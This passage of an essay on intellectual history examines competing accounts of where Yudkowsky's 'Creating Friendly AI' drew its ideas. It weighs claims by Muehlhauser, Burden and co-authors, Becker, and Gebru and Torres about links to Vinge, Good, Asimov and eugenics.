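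In the companion post, Muehlhauser wrote that Vinge had probably done more than anyone else to start discussions of AI risk. But he gave Vinge part of a paragraph and Yudkowsky a long section with a biography. He apologised for the imbalance, explaining that he worked with Yudkowsky. One reader laughed out loud on reaching the heading "Eliezer Yudkowsky" and thought it premature to raise him to "the pantheon of history". Another said the summary had cut their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent.

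A third reader wanted more credit for Vinge and quoted Schmidhuber, who thought Vinge had explored nearly all the obvious topics, including obstacles to the Singularity and the difference between evil and benign superintelligence. This reader wondered whether Yudkowsky would have invented Friendly AI years earlier if he had discovered the Singularity through *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which has a murderous Power, instead of *True Names*. Yudkowsky probably would not have, because by 1998 he knew the novel well enough to name his "Zone Barriers" after it, and in the same essay he warned against programming lasting goals into a superintelligence.

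Muehlhauser criticized Yudkowsky for making up new terms in CFAI for familiar things, such as "supergoals" for final goals, and for citing hardly any of the relevant work. He listed more than thirty publications that Yudkowsky could have used, from a 1952 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch to work published in 2001. The list doesn't show which of these Yudkowsky had read. The complaint about citations is a little too sweeping, because CFAI does acknowledge Lenat, Tooby and Cosmides.

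Muehlhauser also called CFAI brilliant and named nine problems it tackled that academic "machine ethics" had mostly neglected. They include hard takeoff, wireheading and selective support (which Bostrom later called "differential technological development"). But he was comparing CFAI only with that field, and others had already worked on some of these problems. Lenat, for instance, had dealt with wireheading in a running program about twenty years before CFAI.

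### Dating the start of formal work

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone divide the subject into periods in their 2023 history. They regard Good, von Neumann and Vinge as speculative forerunners, and say that reasoning became more rigorous in the 2000s, when writers began to apply decision theory and Bayesian methods. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are the two people they discuss at length from that decade. They summarise the main publications in order, and say that the earlier speculation profoundly influenced later thinkers, but don't trace how it reached them.

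Their description fits CFAI only partly. Yudkowsky used Bayes's theorem throughout, but as Muehlhauser noted, he never wrote of "utility functions". Most of CFAI is argument in prose. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner was more formal than anything in CFAI, so formal work on a small part of the problem began earlier than the chapter suggests.

The chapter also gives Yudkowsky too little credit by attributing to Omohundro and Bostrom a point he had mostly made in CFAI, under the name "convergent subgoals". It fairly credits Bostrom with the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but leaves out that Bostrom had argued for something close to this in 1998, when Yudkowsky believed the opposite. Because the chapter discusses the two men in separate sections, readers don't learn that they argued with each other on a mailing list before either was well known.

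Shorter summaries leave out even more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts the AI safety tradition with "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces the founding premise to Good's 1965 paper and credits Bostrom with formalising it in 2014. This account skips the 1990s, when Vinge quoted Good's argument to a new audience and the Extropians debated it.

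### Histories that run through Vinge

Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, put Vinge at the centre. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they find three reasons in his 1993 paper for expecting technology to transform humanity: progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will build more intelligent ones, and nobody can risk letting a competitor get there first. They argue that these reasons set the basic pattern for nearly everyone who later argued the same.

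The third reason also appears in Yudkowsky's reply to Bill Joy. No document shows that he took it from Vinge, and people had been giving the same reason about weapons for decades. Fisher and Severini compare the structure of arguments, which is a good way to find possible borrowings but can't confirm them.

Later writers found a similar argument in the work of the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Yudkowsky's doubling argument of November 1996 has the same form and arrives at nearly the same date, but he based it on computer chips, and nothing suggests that he had heard of Adams's law.

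In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker finds machines designing better machines in two science fiction stories, John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) and Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Asimov's Machines came from ten rounds in which mathematicians used one artificial brain to help calculate a more complicated one. In a 1951 book review, Good wrote that a machine might overtake people once it could do its own programming. By 1962 he was predicting that a computer able to design a better one would exist by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, which he considered "cheap at the price".

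Some of Becker's links are well documented. Campbell edited Asimov's robot stories and, according to Asimov, "godfathered the robots". Vinge cited both von Neumann and Good. But Becker has only the dates to support the link from Asimov to Good in 1951. Asimov contributed to an anthology that Good edited, but it came out in 1962, so it can't show that Good knew the story in 1951.

The histories also differ on where the idea of machines improving machines began. The earliest sources they list are no more likely than later ones to have influenced Yudkowsky.

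| Account | Earliest source it names | Had Yudkowsky met it by 2001? |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Campbell, "The Last Evolution", 1932 | No evidence |
| Muehlhauser's companion post | Campbell, "The Machine", 1935 | No evidence |
| lukeprog's timeline | Von Neumann, 1948–49, as a precursor, then Good, 1959 | No evidence |
| Burden and co-authors | Good, 1965 | Possibly, through Vinge's essay |

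Asimov's story is a better candidate than Campbell's. It appeared in *I, Robot* together with "Little Lost Robot", which CFAI cites, so Yudkowsky may well have read it.

Becker ends the chapter by placing Yudkowsky and his followers among the "intellectual successors" of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the Singularity. If Becker means that Kurzweil influenced them, the dates don't fit, because Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, four years after CFAI. Yudkowsky may have read Kurzweil's earlier books about intelligent machines, but in 1996 he named Vinge as his source for the Singularity. Becker may only mean that Yudkowsky's followers came to public attention later.

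Reviewers have mostly argued about other parts of the book. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, including immortality. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, reviews it together with a book by Adam Kirsch and objects to a "false symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism", which is a dispute about what transhumanism stands for rather than which transhumanist had an idea first.

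### The argument from eugenics

Gebru and Torres (2024) make the broadest claim about ancestry, arguing that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as people in all areas, has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They call the ideas connecting the two the "TESCREAL bundle", after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the movements' own writings, investigative journalism and earlier scholarship.

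The two explained at a public event how they arrived at the acronym, and Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* records their account. While drafting the paper, they kept having to explain which movements each person belonged to. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, had been active among the Extropians, knew the Cosmist Ben Goertzel well, and ran an institute that shared offices with an Effective Altruist organisation. They invented one name for the whole group to save space.

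Memberships and shared offices are evidence that Yudkowsky had access to ideas, but not that he borrowed them. The shared offices also came too late to affect CFAI, because Bostrom founded his institute in 2005.

In Yudkowsky's case, the Extropian link in the chain is sound, because his dated arguments with other members survive. But the 1996 list messages in Globaia's digest of the paper are about race and eugenics, not AI. They may be evidence of their writers' attitudes, but not of where Yudkowsky found a design for a goal system.

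The connection between eugenics and transhumanism is harder to assess. Torres said at the event that eugenicists developed transhumanism early in the twentieth century, and that a "second wave" of eugenics later replaced selective breeding with technologies such as genetic engineering. By this definition, Yudkowsky's 1996 essay on raising intelligence through brain surgery belongs to the second wave. But if every attempt to enhance people counts as eugenics, the connection is true by definition and is not evidence that the Extropians learned anything from the earlier eugenicists. Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, so somebody would have had to pass the idea on during the thirty years between.

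Even if Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, their argument explains why people might want superhuman minds, but not why Yudkowsky decided that such a mind needed a carefully designed goal, or how he designed it. They count both enthusiasts for rapid AI development and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky as part of the bundle, so belonging to it can't explain how they differ. Yudkowsky moved from the first group to the second while remaining a transhumanist.

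In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts that the label can help identify premises these groups share, but accuses Torres of confusing premises with beliefs. The distinction matters here because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson shared the premise that machines could surpass people, but disagreed about how fast this would happen and what goals the machines would have. The ideas in CFAI came largely out of those disagreements.

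Torres repeats the claim about eugenics in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, which traces the race to build AGI to a movement of the early 1990s with roots in eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) relies on Gebru and Torres for the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement. Neither work adds evidence about what Yudkowsky read.

### Yudkowsky's own account

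Yudkowsky does not seem to have published an account of his debts to Vinge, Good or Drexler in 2025 or 2026. The profiles by the New Statesman and Roose agree with the older evidence about his sources but add little to it. Other writers still cite Vinge and Good. For example, Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) cites Vinge's pieces of 1983 and 1993 and Good's paper of 1965.

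According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky denied in January 2006 that he had neglected the major works on his subject, writing that as far as he could tell "there are no existing major works to cite". Around the same time, he was drafting the chapter in which he credited Good with recursive self-improvement. The two statements are compatible if he saw Good's few paragraphs as the source of one idea and not as a major work on Friendly AI.

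Muehlhauser's research partly supports Yudkowsky, even though his list of more than thirty publications looks like a rebuttal. One reason he compiled the timeline was the small chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he hadn't met elsewhere, and he reported that he found none. Although that literature contained nothing new to him by 2012, it might have saved Yudkowsky some work in 2001, when he was rediscovering Thompson's method for learning from failed actions.
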